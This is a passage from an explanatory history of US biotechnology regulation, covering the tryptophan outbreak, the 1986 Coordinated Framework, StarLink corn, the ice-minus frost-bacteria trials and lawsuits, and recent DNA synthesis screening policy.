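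What went wrong is less clear. In December 1988 Showa Denko introduced a new strain, engineered to produce more tryptophan. Around the same time, it reduced the amount of powdered carbon it used to purify the product. Opponents of genetic engineering blame the strain and supporters blame the filtering, but the changes came too close together for anyone to separate their effects using the records. Both may have contributed, if the new strain made more of some impurity and the weaker filtering let it through. Chemists found several contaminants in the suspect batches, but nobody has fully reproduced the disease in animals with any of them. People also fell ill before the new strain came into use, which suggests that it wasn't the only cause. Some researchers think large doses of tryptophan contributed too.

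A company making an approved drug would have had to tell the FDA about both changes before selling the product, whereas Showa Denko could make them without asking anyone. But a review might not have prevented the outbreak. The suspect tryptophan was more than 99 percent pure, which met the official standard, and even a trial with several hundred patients could have missed a fairly rare illness. Drug approval would probably still have reduced the risk, because someone would have had to ask what impurities the new process introduced.

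Congress did not respond by requiring approval. Under a law it passed in 1994, companies can still sell most dietary supplements without first proving to the FDA that they are safe.

### What drug approval did not cover

The FDA judges whether a medicine is safe and effective for the people who take it. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1981 that the agency could regulate how companies made drugs to protect the quality of the product, but probably not to protect workers, neighbours or the environment. If a factory made pure insulin while engineered bacteria leaked into the sewers, the FDA would have had little basis for refusing approval. Other agencies were responsible for those risks, under a division of labour that the White House set out in 1986.

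Approval also came late. A company could spend years on experiments before it had anything to test in people, and if it abandoned the project before then, it might never deal with the FDA.

Approval is also not designed to prevent misuse. In December 1989 the FDA approved botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, as a treatment for crossed eyes and eyelid spasms. Patients benefited from the tiny doses doctors injected, but a trial in patients could not address the risk that somebody might steal the toxin or make it as a weapon.

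There was one attempt to use the FDA's power to control laboratories. Johnson records that on 22 December 1978, the day NIH published its revised Guidelines, the FDA announced that it intended to propose regulations for recombinant DNA. This was part of Califano's effort to extend the Guidelines to private companies. A company seeking approval for a product made with recombinant DNA would have had to show that it had followed the Guidelines. If it had not, it could have lost the right to sell the product, a far more serious penalty for a drug company than losing a grant. Fredrickson thought Califano's approach had helped explore an alternative to legislation.

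The FDA does not appear to have followed the notice with a binding rule. More than two years later, the Office of Technology Assessment found that the agency had published no official policy on products of genetic engineering. In 1983, Talbot still described companies' compliance with the Guidelines as voluntary. In 1986, the FDA said it needed no new procedures for biotechnology.

The most likely reason is that a company with a safe and effective drug could have argued that the FDA had no legal authority to reject it over laboratory containment. NIH was also relaxing the Guidelines so quickly that the FDA had less and less to enforce. The voluntary scheme of January 1980 gave companies another way to have their work reviewed. But by the mid-1980s, according to the National Academies, several were bypassing the RAC and taking their proposals directly to the agencies that would regulate their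 products.

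## The 1986 Coordinated Framework and regulation by product

A company with a new hormone or vaccine knew that it needed FDA approval. By the mid-1980s, other products were ready to be tested outdoors, such as bacteria meant to protect crops from frost and plants that made their own insecticide, but it was much less clear who would review them. NIH had reviewed the first proposals to release engineered organisms outdoors, and a lawsuit over one of them was holding up field trials. Congress had passed no law to regulate the products of genetic engineering.

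### The White House policy

In the spring of 1984 the Reagan administration formed a working group of federal agencies to decide whether existing laws were enough to regulate biotechnology. The group published a proposal that December. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the final policy, the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*, on 26 June 1986.

The group concluded that the country didn't need a new law. The FDA, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would divide the new products according to use, under statutes they already enforced. Where several agencies had authority over the same product, one would usually take the lead. This is product-based regulation, in which the rules depend on what a product is and how people use it, not on the technique used to make it.

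The group gave two main reasons for relying on existing laws. First, these laws could protect the public immediately and give companies certainty about the rules, while a new law would take time. Second, the products had so many different uses that no single statute seemed to fit them all. The group also wanted to avoid "impeding the growth of an infant industry". It probably helped that the administration could do this without Congress, where every earlier bill on recombinant DNA had failed.

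The 1984 proposal included a Biotechnology Science Board to review the agencies' work. Many commenters complained to the FDA that another layer of review would delay approvals. The administration instead set up a coordinating committee, which Hoffmann (1989) describes as less powerful because it could not supervise the agencies or review their decisions.

The table shows the main divisions, with the laws as they stood in 1986.

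| Product | Agency | Statute | What brings the product under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drugs, vaccines and similar medicines | FDA | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act; Public Health Service Act | Intended medical use |
| Food additives | FDA | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Adding a substance that experts don't generally recognise as safe |
| Whole foods, except meat and poultry | FDA | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Evidence that a food is unsafe, usually after it is on sale |
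| Crops and other plants | USDA | Plant Pest Act; Plant Quarantine Act | Genetic material from a plant pest, or reason to think the plant is one |
| Animal vaccines | USDA | Virus-Serum-Toxin Act | Intended veterinary use |
| Pesticides, including microbes | EPA | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act | Intended to kill or repel a pest |
| Pesticide residues in food | EPA sets limits; FDA enforces them | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Presence of the pesticide in food |
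| Other microbes, such as those for treating waste | EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act | Deliberate combination of genes from different genera |

The policy closed part of the gap the NIH Guidelines had left. A company that wanted to test an engineered microbe outdoors now had to deal with the EPA, USDA or both, even if it had never taken public money. The rules for laboratory work did not change. Federal funders would approve the research they paid for, and companies without federal money could request a review voluntarily. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which in 1980 had wanted two more years to decide how to protect biotechnology workers, concluded that its existing powers were adequate and issued no special rule. So a company that kept its organisms indoors was still largely free of binding federal rules on containment until it had a product to sell.

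### One crop, three agencies

*StarLink* (Uchtmann, 2002) follows a type of corn (maize) that fell under the authority of all three agencies. StarLink had two added genes. One let it survive a weedkiller, and the other, from a soil bacterium called *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), made the plant itself produce Cry9C, a protein that kills certain caterpillars. Farmers had long applied Bt proteins by spraying them on crops.

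USDA assessed whether the corn might harm other plants. The developer, Plant Genetic Systems, ran field trials at various sites in 1996 and 1997. It didn't need full permits, because USDA let developers of lower-risk plants notify the department instead if the plants met six conditions, including that the new gene was stable and caused no plant disease. USDA therefore prepared no environmental assessment for these trials. The company's successor, AgrEvo, then petitioned for "nonregulated status", which would end USDA's oversight. USDA granted the petition in May 1998, after a public comment period and an environmental assessment. It found that StarLink caused no plant disease and was no more likely to become a weed than corn bred conventionally for the same traits.

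The EPA treated Cry9C as a pesticide and applied two standards. To register it for use, the agency had to find that it would cause no unreasonable harm to the environment, which meant weighing risks against benefits. To allow it in food, the agency needed "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", whatever the benefits. Cry9C failed the second test because it might cause allergies. *StarLink Corn Controversy* (Segarra and Rawson, 2001) explains that it resisted heat and did not break down easily in digestion, and the CDC adds that it shared several molecular properties with known food allergens. So in May 1998 the EPA approved StarLink for animal feed and industrial use only. Farmers had to leave a 660-foot buffer around each field and keep corn from the buffer out of food too.

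The FDA had the smallest role before sale. Taylor and Tick's *The StarLink Case* describes its job as reviewing the company's assessment of everything in the plant except the pesticide, and raising any questions. Under a policy the FDA adopted in 1992, companies consulted it about new crop varieties, but whole foods didn't normally need its approval. Its main power applied after sale, when it could remove unlawful food from the market.

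It needed that power in September 2000, when a laboratory working for the campaign group Genetically Engineered Food Alert found StarLink DNA in store-bought taco shells. The DNA soon turned up in other foods. StarLink made up only about half a percent of American corn, but farmers and grain companies routinely mix corn from many fields, and some pollen had probably drifted beyond the buffers. Aventis, which owned StarLink by then, gave up StarLink's registration and spent millions of dollars buying back corn. According to a bulletin from CTAHR, the University of Hawaii's agriculture college, the recalls, buybacks and lawsuits cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the value of the American corn crop fell by an estimated 7 percent for at least a year.

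### Does the technique matter?

The argument for regulating products is that an organism's danger depends on its traits, and both breeding and genetic engineering can produce dangerous ones. It would be strange to study an engineered weedkiller-resistant plant for years but ignore a similar plant because it was bred. The Office of Science and Technology Policy pointed out that the new methods were more precise than the old ones and could yield identical products. The FDA didn't want to regulate based on "a priori assumptions about certain processes". An expert group convened by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, made up mostly of wealthy industrial countries, had found no scientific basis for laws aimed specifically at recombinant DNA.

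This is persuasive about the technique, but it doesn't follow that the old laws were good enough. Even if moving a gene is no riskier than crossing two plants, an engineer can make things that a breeder can't, such as corn that produces a bacterial insecticide. Congress wrote the statutes without such products in mind, and the EPA had to regulate some living bacteria under a law about toxic chemicals.

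StarLink shows the strength and the weakness of product-based regulation. The EPA examined the protein's properties, as supporters of this approach would want, and identified the possible allergy before anyone sold the corn. But control after approval failed. Taylor and Tick explain that pesticide law relies on farmers following the label, residues that tend to wash off or decay, and established tests to catch illegal amounts. StarLink's pesticide was inside the grain and could spread in pollen, and once the farmer had sold the crop, nobody further along the supply chain had much reason to keep it separate. The EPA said afterwards that it would no longer approve such crops for animal feed alone.

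A special law on engineered crops might have forced someone to ask how the grain trade worked, but it could easily have missed the same problem. StarLink is therefore strong evidence that the old statutes fitted engineered crops badly, but much weaker evidence that genetic engineering is itself hazardous. When Taylor and Tick wrote, scientists still hadn't established whether Cry9C was a human allergen.

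### Triggers that depend on the process

Product-based regulation is also difficult in practice because American researchers test thousands of new plant selections every year, and USDA can't examine them all. It needs some way to choose which ones to examine, and the easiest is to go by the method used to make each plant.

Under the 1986 policy, the EPA would use the Toxic Substances Control Act to review microbes in which somebody had deliberately combined genes from different genera, the grouping above species. It would not review a bacterium that had picked up the same gene naturally. In the conference panel discussion *Enforcement of Regulations* (Rogers, Glass and colleagues, 1989), Edward Lee Rogers, a lawyer, doubted that such categories were useful. They do seem a crude guide to risk, since adding a harmless gene from another genus triggers review, while adding a worrying one from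 the same genus may not.

USDA's plant-pest trigger is an even clearer case. To protect farming, the department may restrict plant pests, which are organisms that can injure plants. It regulates an engineered plant if the source of the new gene, the plant that receives it or the organism used to transfer it is a pest, or if it has some other reason to suspect a plant pest. The law firm Duane Morris' *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026) uses Bt corn as an example. Developers commonly insert the Bt gene with a disarmed form of *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a bacterium that causes plant disease. *Agrobacterium* is on USDA's list of pests, so the department regulates the corn, although neither corn nor *Bacillus thuringiensis*, the source of the gene, is a pest.

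If the developer put the same gene into the same corn without using a plant pest, the corn would be just as safe or dangerous, but USDA might have no grounds to regulate it. The plant-pest trigger gives USDA legal grounds to review most engineered crops, but it is a poor guide to which ones need review.

### The European approach

The European Union has regulated the process openly since 1990. Anyone who wants to release or sell an organism whose genes have been altered in a way that doesn't happen through mating or natural recombination must first get authorisation. StarLink would have needed authorisation because it was engineered. This leaves fewer gaps, since an unusual use doesn't exempt a product from review.

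But European lawmakers have had to decide which processes their rules cover. They exempted older methods of causing random mutations with radiation or chemicals. In 2018 the EU's highest court held that the full rules applied to plants made by gene editing, which can make small, precise changes to a plant's own DNA. The EU has since moved some way towards the American position. *EU passes gene editing regulation* (Davies, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation with simpler approvals for gene-edited plants.

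### Attempts at reform

The White House has revised the American policy twice without replacing the underlying statutes. In 1992 it told agencies to concentrate on products that posed an unreasonable risk, judging them by their characteristics and the environment they would enter. The January 2017 revision, drafted after three public meetings, mainly clarified which agency did what.

USDA went further in 2020 with a rule that exempted plants with certain changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. The rule also replaced the old petitions with a quicker review of the plant's traits and the risk that it would become a pest. This brought the department closer to actually regulating by product. Farm and environmental groups sued. According to Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions of US Department of Agriculture*, they argued that engineered crops could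 now be tested outdoors and planted commercially without federal approval.

On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the rule. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms* reports that the judge faulted USDA for, among other things, failing to analyse conflicting scientific evidence about the exemption for changes that breeding could produce. But he rejected the claim that the law required USDA to include its powers over noxious weeds in the rule. The decision seems to leave room for a similar rule with better reasoning. It also left earlier clearances in place, and USDA had already exempted at least 99 plants.

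The plant-pest trigger then came back into force. APHIS, the USDA branch responsible for these rules, resumed permits under the old procedures in January 2025 and petitions in March, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. Since July 2025 USDA has no longer prepared, for each petition, the kind of environmental analysis under the National Environmental Policy Act that it prepared for StarLink. Mondaq's *USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered For Insect Resistance* describes a March 2026 decision under the restored rules to deregulate a Bayer corn that protects itself from rootworm.

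USDA still wants to change the system. In May 2026 it asked the public whether it should keep treating engineered and conventional organisms differently, according to National Law Review's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026). It also planned to propose exempting products it had already cleared, as well as plants and microbes that the EPA regulates. National Law Review's *USDA’s 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (2026) says the proposal was due in July and had not appeared by early August. Under the second exemption, USDA might never review a crop like StarLink, which would remove some duplication but leave the EPA to notice any danger to other crops.

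Meanwhile, developers are filing petitions under the old rules. In November 2026, USDA invited comments on a soybean from Mozza Foods that makes three of the proteins in cow's milk. The soybean is subject to the rules because Mozza used disarmed *Agrobacterium* to insert the genes and because the plant contains short stretches of DNA from that bacterium and from a plant virus. USDA's draft assessment finds it unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than ordinary soybeans. The more obvious danger is to people with milk allergies, if the crop gets mixed with other soybeans as StarLink did with other corn, but the FDA is responsible for that food safety question.

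## The ice-minus field trials and the use of lawsuits

When the White House wrote its 1986 policy, a lawsuit over a bacterium meant to protect crops from frost was holding up field trials. Two California groups wanted to release the bacterium outdoors, a university team that needed NIH's permission and a company that didn't. Both had to wait until April 1987, largely for different reasons.

### How the bacterium works

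Water on a leaf can stay liquid several degrees below freezing unless something gives ice crystals a place to start. *Pseudomonas syringae*, a common plant bacterium, has a surface protein that does this, so plants that carry the bacterium suffer frost damage at temperatures they might otherwise survive. *Testing The Future* (Baskin, 1987) credits the discovery to Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and others in the 1970s. They then removed the gene for the protein, and the altered bacteria became known as ice-minus.

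Lindow hoped that ice-minus bacteria applied to young plants would crowd out the ordinary strains on their leaves. Advanced Genetic Sciences (AGS), an Oakland company, developed the idea into Frostban, a spray containing two altered strains. Lindow's laboratory had supplied the company with material, according to The Scientist's *Release Also Frees Scientist*. In laboratory trials, Frostban protected plants down to 23°F (−5°C), according to The San Francisco Examiner's *Judge delays Brentwood test of gene-altered frost inhibitor* (1987), and frost was costing American farmers an estimated $1.6 billion a year.

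Baskin writes that almost everyone considered the altered bacteria harmless. They had lost a gene and gained nothing foreign, and similar strains without the protein already existed in nature. Some people living near a proposed test site worried that the bacteria would drift into the clouds, alter how ice formed there, and change the weather. A small trial was very unlikely to do that, but it also couldn't rule out the effect for a product that farmers might spray over whole regions. Meanwhile, AGS was selling the natural, ice-making bacteria to ski resorts for their snow machines.

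### Two applications

NIH banned all releases of recombinant organisms in 1976. In 1978 it gave its director the power to make exceptions. The director suggested that clearer standards for exceptions might follow, but none did. By mid-1983 NIH had approved three releases. Technical problems stopped two, Stanford's test of corn and Cornell's test of tomato and tobacco plants. The third, approved on 1 June 1983, was a plan by Lindow and his colleague Nickolas Panopoulos to put ice-minus bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans in northern California. They needed NIH's approval because Berkeley took NIH money for recombinant DNA research.

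AGS first applied to test Frostban that year. The EPA didn't start regulating engineered microbes until 1984, so the company applied to NIH under the voluntary scheme, though no federal rule clearly required it to.

### Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler

In September 1983 the Foundation on Economic Trends, a Washington group led by Jeremy Rifkin, sued the officials responsible for NIH's decision. Other groups and individuals joined the suit, and the plaintiffs later added the University of California as a defendant. Rifkin had already opposed the patent on Chakrabarty's bacterium, but this time he had a law that better suited his purpose.

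The National Environmental Policy Act requires every federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. The agency usually begins with a short environmental assessment. If this shows no significant effect, the agency may go ahead. Otherwise it must write an environmental impact statement, which covers the known risks and the alternatives and can take several years. The agency may still approve a project with serious risks, as long as it has considered them and made its reasoning public.

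NIH had written neither document for the Berkeley experiment. The RAC had reviewed the proposal, but it was not responsible for applying environmental law. In mid-May 1984, about a week before the test was due to start, Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. He wrote that he was not competent to judge the science and would decide only whether NIH had followed the law. He also examined the 1978 change closely. NIH's only published reason for allowing exceptions was that some banned experiments might be worth doing, for example to measure risk. The director had then refused to limit releases to experiments that measured risk, and had put off setting standards. Sirica stopped the Berkeley test and barred NIH from approving any other release.

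On 27 February 1985, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, the D.C. Circuit upheld the order against the Berkeley test but lifted the general ban on NIH approving other releases. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that NIH had not shown "the rigorous attention to environmental concerns demanded by law". The test could go ahead once NIH had completed an adequate assessment. The court warned that it would stop other releases too if NIH was equally careless with them.

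The result was reasonable, because the court was asking for a document that NIH could probably have produced quickly. A biotechnology executive told Howland (1987), in *Regulation for the Deliberate Release of Biotechnology Products*, that staff could prepare an environmental assessment in several weeks from tests they had already done. If NIH had prepared one in 1983, the Foundation would have had a much weaker case.

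### Why the suit could not stop a company

Sirica could halt a university experiment because it depended on approval from NIH, a federal agency. If a company with no NIH money sprayed bacteria on its own land without seeking anyone's approval, there would be no agency decision to challenge under the Act. Howland reports that the injunction specifically exempted private firms.

The Foundation tried to get around this by asking a court to stop NIH from approving releases by companies. Judge Aubrey Robinson refused on 25 June 1985. According to Pink Sheet, he ruled that NIH was allowed to review industry's proposals but didn't have to. Even if the Foundation had won, companies would only have lost a review they had requested voluntarily, and they could then have released their organisms without one. The voluntary scheme also put cautious companies at a disadvantage to those that didn't seek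 NIH's approval, because seeking it gave opponents a federal decision to challenge.

The suit still seems to have influenced companies that it didn't bind. Howland writes that two of them, Cetus Madison and BioTechnica, are believed to have suspended their own field tests. Howland gives no reason, but they may have feared bad publicity or another lawsuit.

The EPA began treating frost-preventing bacteria as pesticides, which a company could not test in the field without the agency's permission. It had usually exempted trials on ten acres or less, but it decided to review even small tests of engineered microbes. AGS now needed a federal permit, which opponents could challenge in court. The courts did not require the EPA to write impact statements, reasoning that protecting the environment was already its job, so the Foundation had to argue about pesticide law instead. ELR's *Foundation on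 Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) records that the Foundation lost when a federal court upheld the permit on 6 March.

### The rooftop experiment and Monterey County

In November 1985, the EPA approved a test of Frostban on strawberries in Monterey County. To show that the bacteria would not harm other plants, AGS had submitted results from injecting them into fruit and nut trees. The EPA later learned that the trees had been outdoors, on the roof of the company's building in Oakland.

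John Bedbrook, the company's research director, explained this to a House subcommittee in March 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Should Have Been Notified of Bacteria Test, Official Admits* (1986), he said the researchers hadn't considered it a field test because they thought the trees would contain the bacteria. He conceded that "with hindsight" they should have told the EPA. (The experiment took place in February 1985. Some later reports say 1986, which can't be right if the company used the results to get a permit in November 1985.)

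The EPA suspended the permit that month, fined AGS $20,000 and accused it of falsely documenting the tests. The agency later reduced the charge to failing to report the conditions adequately, lowered the fine to $13,000 and dropped an allegation that the bacteria had made the trees ill. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Gives Genetics Firm Go-Ahead for Outdoor Bacteria Tests* (1986) reports that AGS repeated the experiments indoors and regained permission in September. Although the fine still stood, Joseph Bouckaert, the company's president, took this as "confirmation of the integrity and quality" of its research and staff.

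The fine was small for a company with investors, but the suspension was a real penalty because it barred AGS for six months from running the trial it needed to develop its product.

AGS had also failed to consult anyone in Monterey County. Sam Karas, who chaired the county's board of supervisors, told the House subcommittee it was "unconscionable" that the EPA and the state had approved the test without notifying the county. The supervisors banned such tests for 45 days early in 1986 and later refused AGS a permit. The county stopped the company's first field trial, which the Foundation's federal lawsuits had not done, by using the same kind of local power that Cambridge had used ten years before.

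### The trials of April 1987

AGS found another site near Brentwood, in Contra Costa County, and California's agriculture department approved a test there on a fifth of an acre. Opponents went to state court and won a short delay. On 23 April 1987 a judge in Sacramento refused to delay the test further, finding "no credible evidence" that it could do harm. That night vandals cut through the fence and pulled up about 2,000 of the 2,400 strawberry plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plants Used in UC's Genetic Engineering Test Uprooted*. The plants were back in the ground by morning.

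Julie Lindemann, an AGS scientist, sprayed them on 24 April in a white protective suit and respirator, which the state required. EPA staff ran about 60 vacuum pumps around the field to catch drifting bacteria, and state technicians took their own samples alongside the company's. Five days later Lindow planted potatoes coated with ice-minus bacteria near Tulelake, close to the Oregon border. Vandals later uprooted plants there too.

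No problems had appeared by the time the Brentwood test ended about six weeks later. Treated plants that AGS took back to its laboratory survived temperatures several degrees colder than untreated ones. A second trial began that December on 17,500 plants covering nearly an acre, and the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988) quotes Bouckaert as saying Frostban had "effectively protected" them. The results are encouraging, but they come from the company that hoped to sell the spray, and a laboratory freezing test doesn't show that the spray would save a farmer's crop.

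The trials are also limited evidence of safety, because a plot of less than an acre could reveal little about rare effects or widespread use on farms. "Frostban was applied and the world didn't stop," Bedbrook said in the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*. This was a fair answer to anyone who had predicted immediate disaster.

The underlying difficulty, as Fogleman (1987) explains in *Regulating Science*, is that nobody can fully assess the risks of a release until after it has happened. Rifkin wanted a worldwide moratorium until scientists knew more about the long-term effects. He correctly pointed out that living bacteria can multiply and spread, and that nobody can recall them to the laboratory, which is a good reason to begin with small plots and harmless strains. But a complete moratorium would have prevented the field tests that could supply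 much of the missing knowledge. Rebecca Goldburg, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, thought regulators could judge each test on its own risks, which seems the better policy for a bacterium like ice-minus.

### What the delay cost and what it achieved

By Baskin's count, Lindow's test took five years to launch. AGS waited about four years from its first application. The lawsuit clearly delayed Lindow, since a court order stopped his experiment days before it was due to begin, but it explains less of AGS's delay. AGS had its EPA permit by November 1985 but did not spray strawberry plants for another 17 months, mainly because of Monterey County's opposition, the company's own rooftop experiment and the search for a new site. Baskin also blames federal agencies that had not yet decided how to regulate releases.

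While they waited, AGS and Lindow both ran outdoor tests of frost-preventing bacteria they had made by older mutation methods. These methods were largely unregulated, although they were cruder and less predictable than removing one gene. The delay therefore kept only the more precisely altered bacteria out of the field, which was a poor result for safety and supports the case for regulating products by their traits.

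The controversy also hurt other companies. Winston Brill, by then research director at Agracetus, told Baskin that "more than a handful" of firms had stopped working on engineered microbes for release. A trade association's quick survey got too few answers to confirm this. Mycogen avoided releasing live engineered bacteria by killing them before spraying and using the dead cells as capsules for an insecticide. Some analysts said the controversy had scared off investors in agricultural biotechnology, while others thought the stock market crash of October 1987 had done far more damage.

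Companies also became more careful about the public. Crop Genetics International, a Maryland firm that wanted to test a microbial pesticide, hired a committee of policy experts that included William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the EPA. The company met federal officials before applying for permits, asked them to help design the experiments and held town meetings near the proposed sites. Its chief scientist said that what had happened to AGS was "very sobering" and that dealing with public concern was now a necessary part of doing business.

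The review of releases improved as well. In 1983 NIH had approved the Berkeley test without any written study of its environmental effects. The EPA reviewed the company's data before the 1987 Brentwood trial, and government scientists measured how far the bacteria drifted and how long they survived. Lindow complained that the monitoring took time away from other things he wanted to study. The lawsuit deserves some credit for the change, but probably not most of it. A House subcommittee had criticised NIH's reviews in February 1984, before Sirica ruled, and the EPA was already moving to regulate engineered microbes.

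AGS hoped to sell Frostban by 1990, but the product never reached the market, and it is unclear how much the delay contributed. Bedbrook said in 1988 that the company still had to test the spray on several other crops, in larger fields and in different regions, so it had a lot left to prove even after the legal fight ended.

### What a lawsuit could force

The Foundation's other suits also depended largely on finding a federal agency that had skipped a step. It challenged USDA for licensing a live pig vaccine with one gene removed. USDA suspended the licence for two weeks, wrote an environmental assessment that found no significant impact, and then let the company sell the vaccine. Howland observes that suits under the Act often delay a federal decision without changing it. The company seeking a licence usually supplies the data for the assessment, and its experts have a financial reason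 not to find a problem.

Lawsuits sometimes caused more substantial delays. In 1985 the Foundation won an injunction against a military laboratory for experiments with airborne germs, because the Department of Defense had not adequately assessed the environmental effects. The department then had to carry out a full study.

But once an agency had done the required work, judges mostly deferred to it. In 1989, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen*, a federal court ruled that NIH did not have to update its impact statement on the Guidelines, because new developments had not raised the risks beyond those NIH had already considered. Plaintiffs also had to show that a policy had injured them. The Scientist's *Suits on Biotech Rules Dismissed* reports that Rifkin failed to show this when he challenged the 1986 policy.

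On the same day, the judge dismissed another of Rifkin's suits as premature. That suit could have affected companies more directly. Rifkin wanted the EPA to license the release of engineered organisms only to those who could pay to undo any resulting damage.

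## Private biology since 2000: DNA suppliers and research without federal money

Jeremy Rifkin's lawsuits, like the NIH Guidelines, dealt with unintended harm. Since the 1990s officials have worried more that someone might make a dangerous organism on purpose. They have tried to prevent this largely by attaching conditions to federal research money, as NIH did in 1976, although someone planning an attack doesn't need that money.

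### How weapons dropped out of the early debate

Around the time of Asilomar, people discussing the risks of biotechnology deliberately treated accidents and misuse as separate issues, according to the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026). The Guidelines dealt with accidents. On 28 June 1982 the RAC considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, but decided against it. According to Johnson, this was because a convention that many countries had adopted in 1972, including the United States and the Soviet Union, already prohibited developing such weapons, and the committee thought its wording was broad enough to cover the new techniques.

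A ban in the Guidelines would have added little, because it would have bound only scientists with federal grants, who were unlikely to build a weapon while NIH was paying for their work. But the convention is an agreement between governments, and neither it nor the Guidelines made anyone responsible for noticing a private group that wanted dangerous microbes.

Such groups appeared in the 1990s. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to acquire and release anthrax bacteria, but its strain was a harmless one used in vaccines. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve gas. Around the same time an American, Larry Wayne Harris, bought plague bacteria by fraud. In 2001 someone sent anthrax through the US mail, infecting 22 people and killing five of them.

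Congress responded in 2002 with a law that restricted who could have access to certain dangerous microbes and toxins. Earlier rules had covered only their transfer. Because the new restrictions were set by statute, they applied to companies as well as universities. Congress had passed none of the recombinant DNA bills of the late 1970s, when the research had no known victims.

In a 2004 report, the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, described a "dual-use dilemma" in which the same research can be beneficial and also help someone cause serious harm. The report led the government to set up an advisory board on biosecurity (protection against deliberate misuse).

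### How DNA suppliers check their orders

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. Until then, the obvious way to keep a virus from someone had been to control existing samples. After the experiment, governments also had to think about the companies that make DNA to order.

Those companies do on a large scale what Genentech's chemists did for insulin. A scientist today can type a sequence into a supplier's website and receive a whole gene, and some laboratories print DNA themselves with benchtop machines.

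Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, describes the usual checks in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares each order with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, its staff look into the customer, the customer's institution and the planned use, then decide whether to make the DNA.

Private companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to the mid-2000s, when private developers wrote screening software that suppliers could choose to use. In 2009 suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common procedure for checking both orders and customers. The federal health department published nonbinding guidance in 2010.

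The consortium's rules cover only companies that join, and Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Checking costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale, so a rival that doesn't check may win the customer.

Following the NIH Guidelines also helped the drug companies of 1980 protect their product, but checking an order doesn't improve the DNA a supplier sells. Checking can spare a supplier the disgrace of having helped an attacker, but attacks are rare, and a supplier that doesn't check saves money on every order. Most victims of an attack would have no connection with the supplier.

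It is hard to say how many suppliers screen their orders and customers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), staff of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio set a 2030 target of more than 80 percent of companies screening both. The target suggests they think coverage is still well short of complete.

### The 2024 framework and its replacement

The government's first attempt to make the checks compulsory applied to buyers. On 29 April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.) ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that anyone who received federal money for life-science research had to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the framework.

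This was a new use of a funding condition. The NIH Guidelines had governed how scientists ran their own experiments. By limiting which suppliers scientists could buy from, the framework put pressure on companies that had never applied for a grant. A supplier that refused to screen could still do business, but it would lose every customer with federal life-science funding.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", which told agencies to revise or replace the framework, although it had only just started. The new version came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. In the meantime suppliers had to guess what the government would want. On 2 October, Ram (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a broader screening standard was due to apply from 13 October and that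 the government hadn't issued the guidance it had promised.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the 2026 policy in detail. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, works on nuclear and biological security and wants Congress to make screening compulsory for everyone. Under the policy, scientists with federal life-science money must buy from suppliers that the government has certified. To qualify, a supplier has to:

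- screen orders above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify who its customers are;
- report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

NIST will also test suppliers and their software. This is the main improvement on the 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers to report their own compliance. A scientist who breaks the policy's rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so a university that took grant payments while ignoring the rules could face a fraud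 case.

It is too early to know how well this will work, because the policy takes full effect only in October 2027 and NIST's duties depend on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on coverage in *Science*, describes the reactions of several American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the funds for so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

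The policy still doesn't cover a laboratory or company that takes no federal money. It says agencies should carry it out in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for doing so. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may well screen everyone, since they will already have the system running, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

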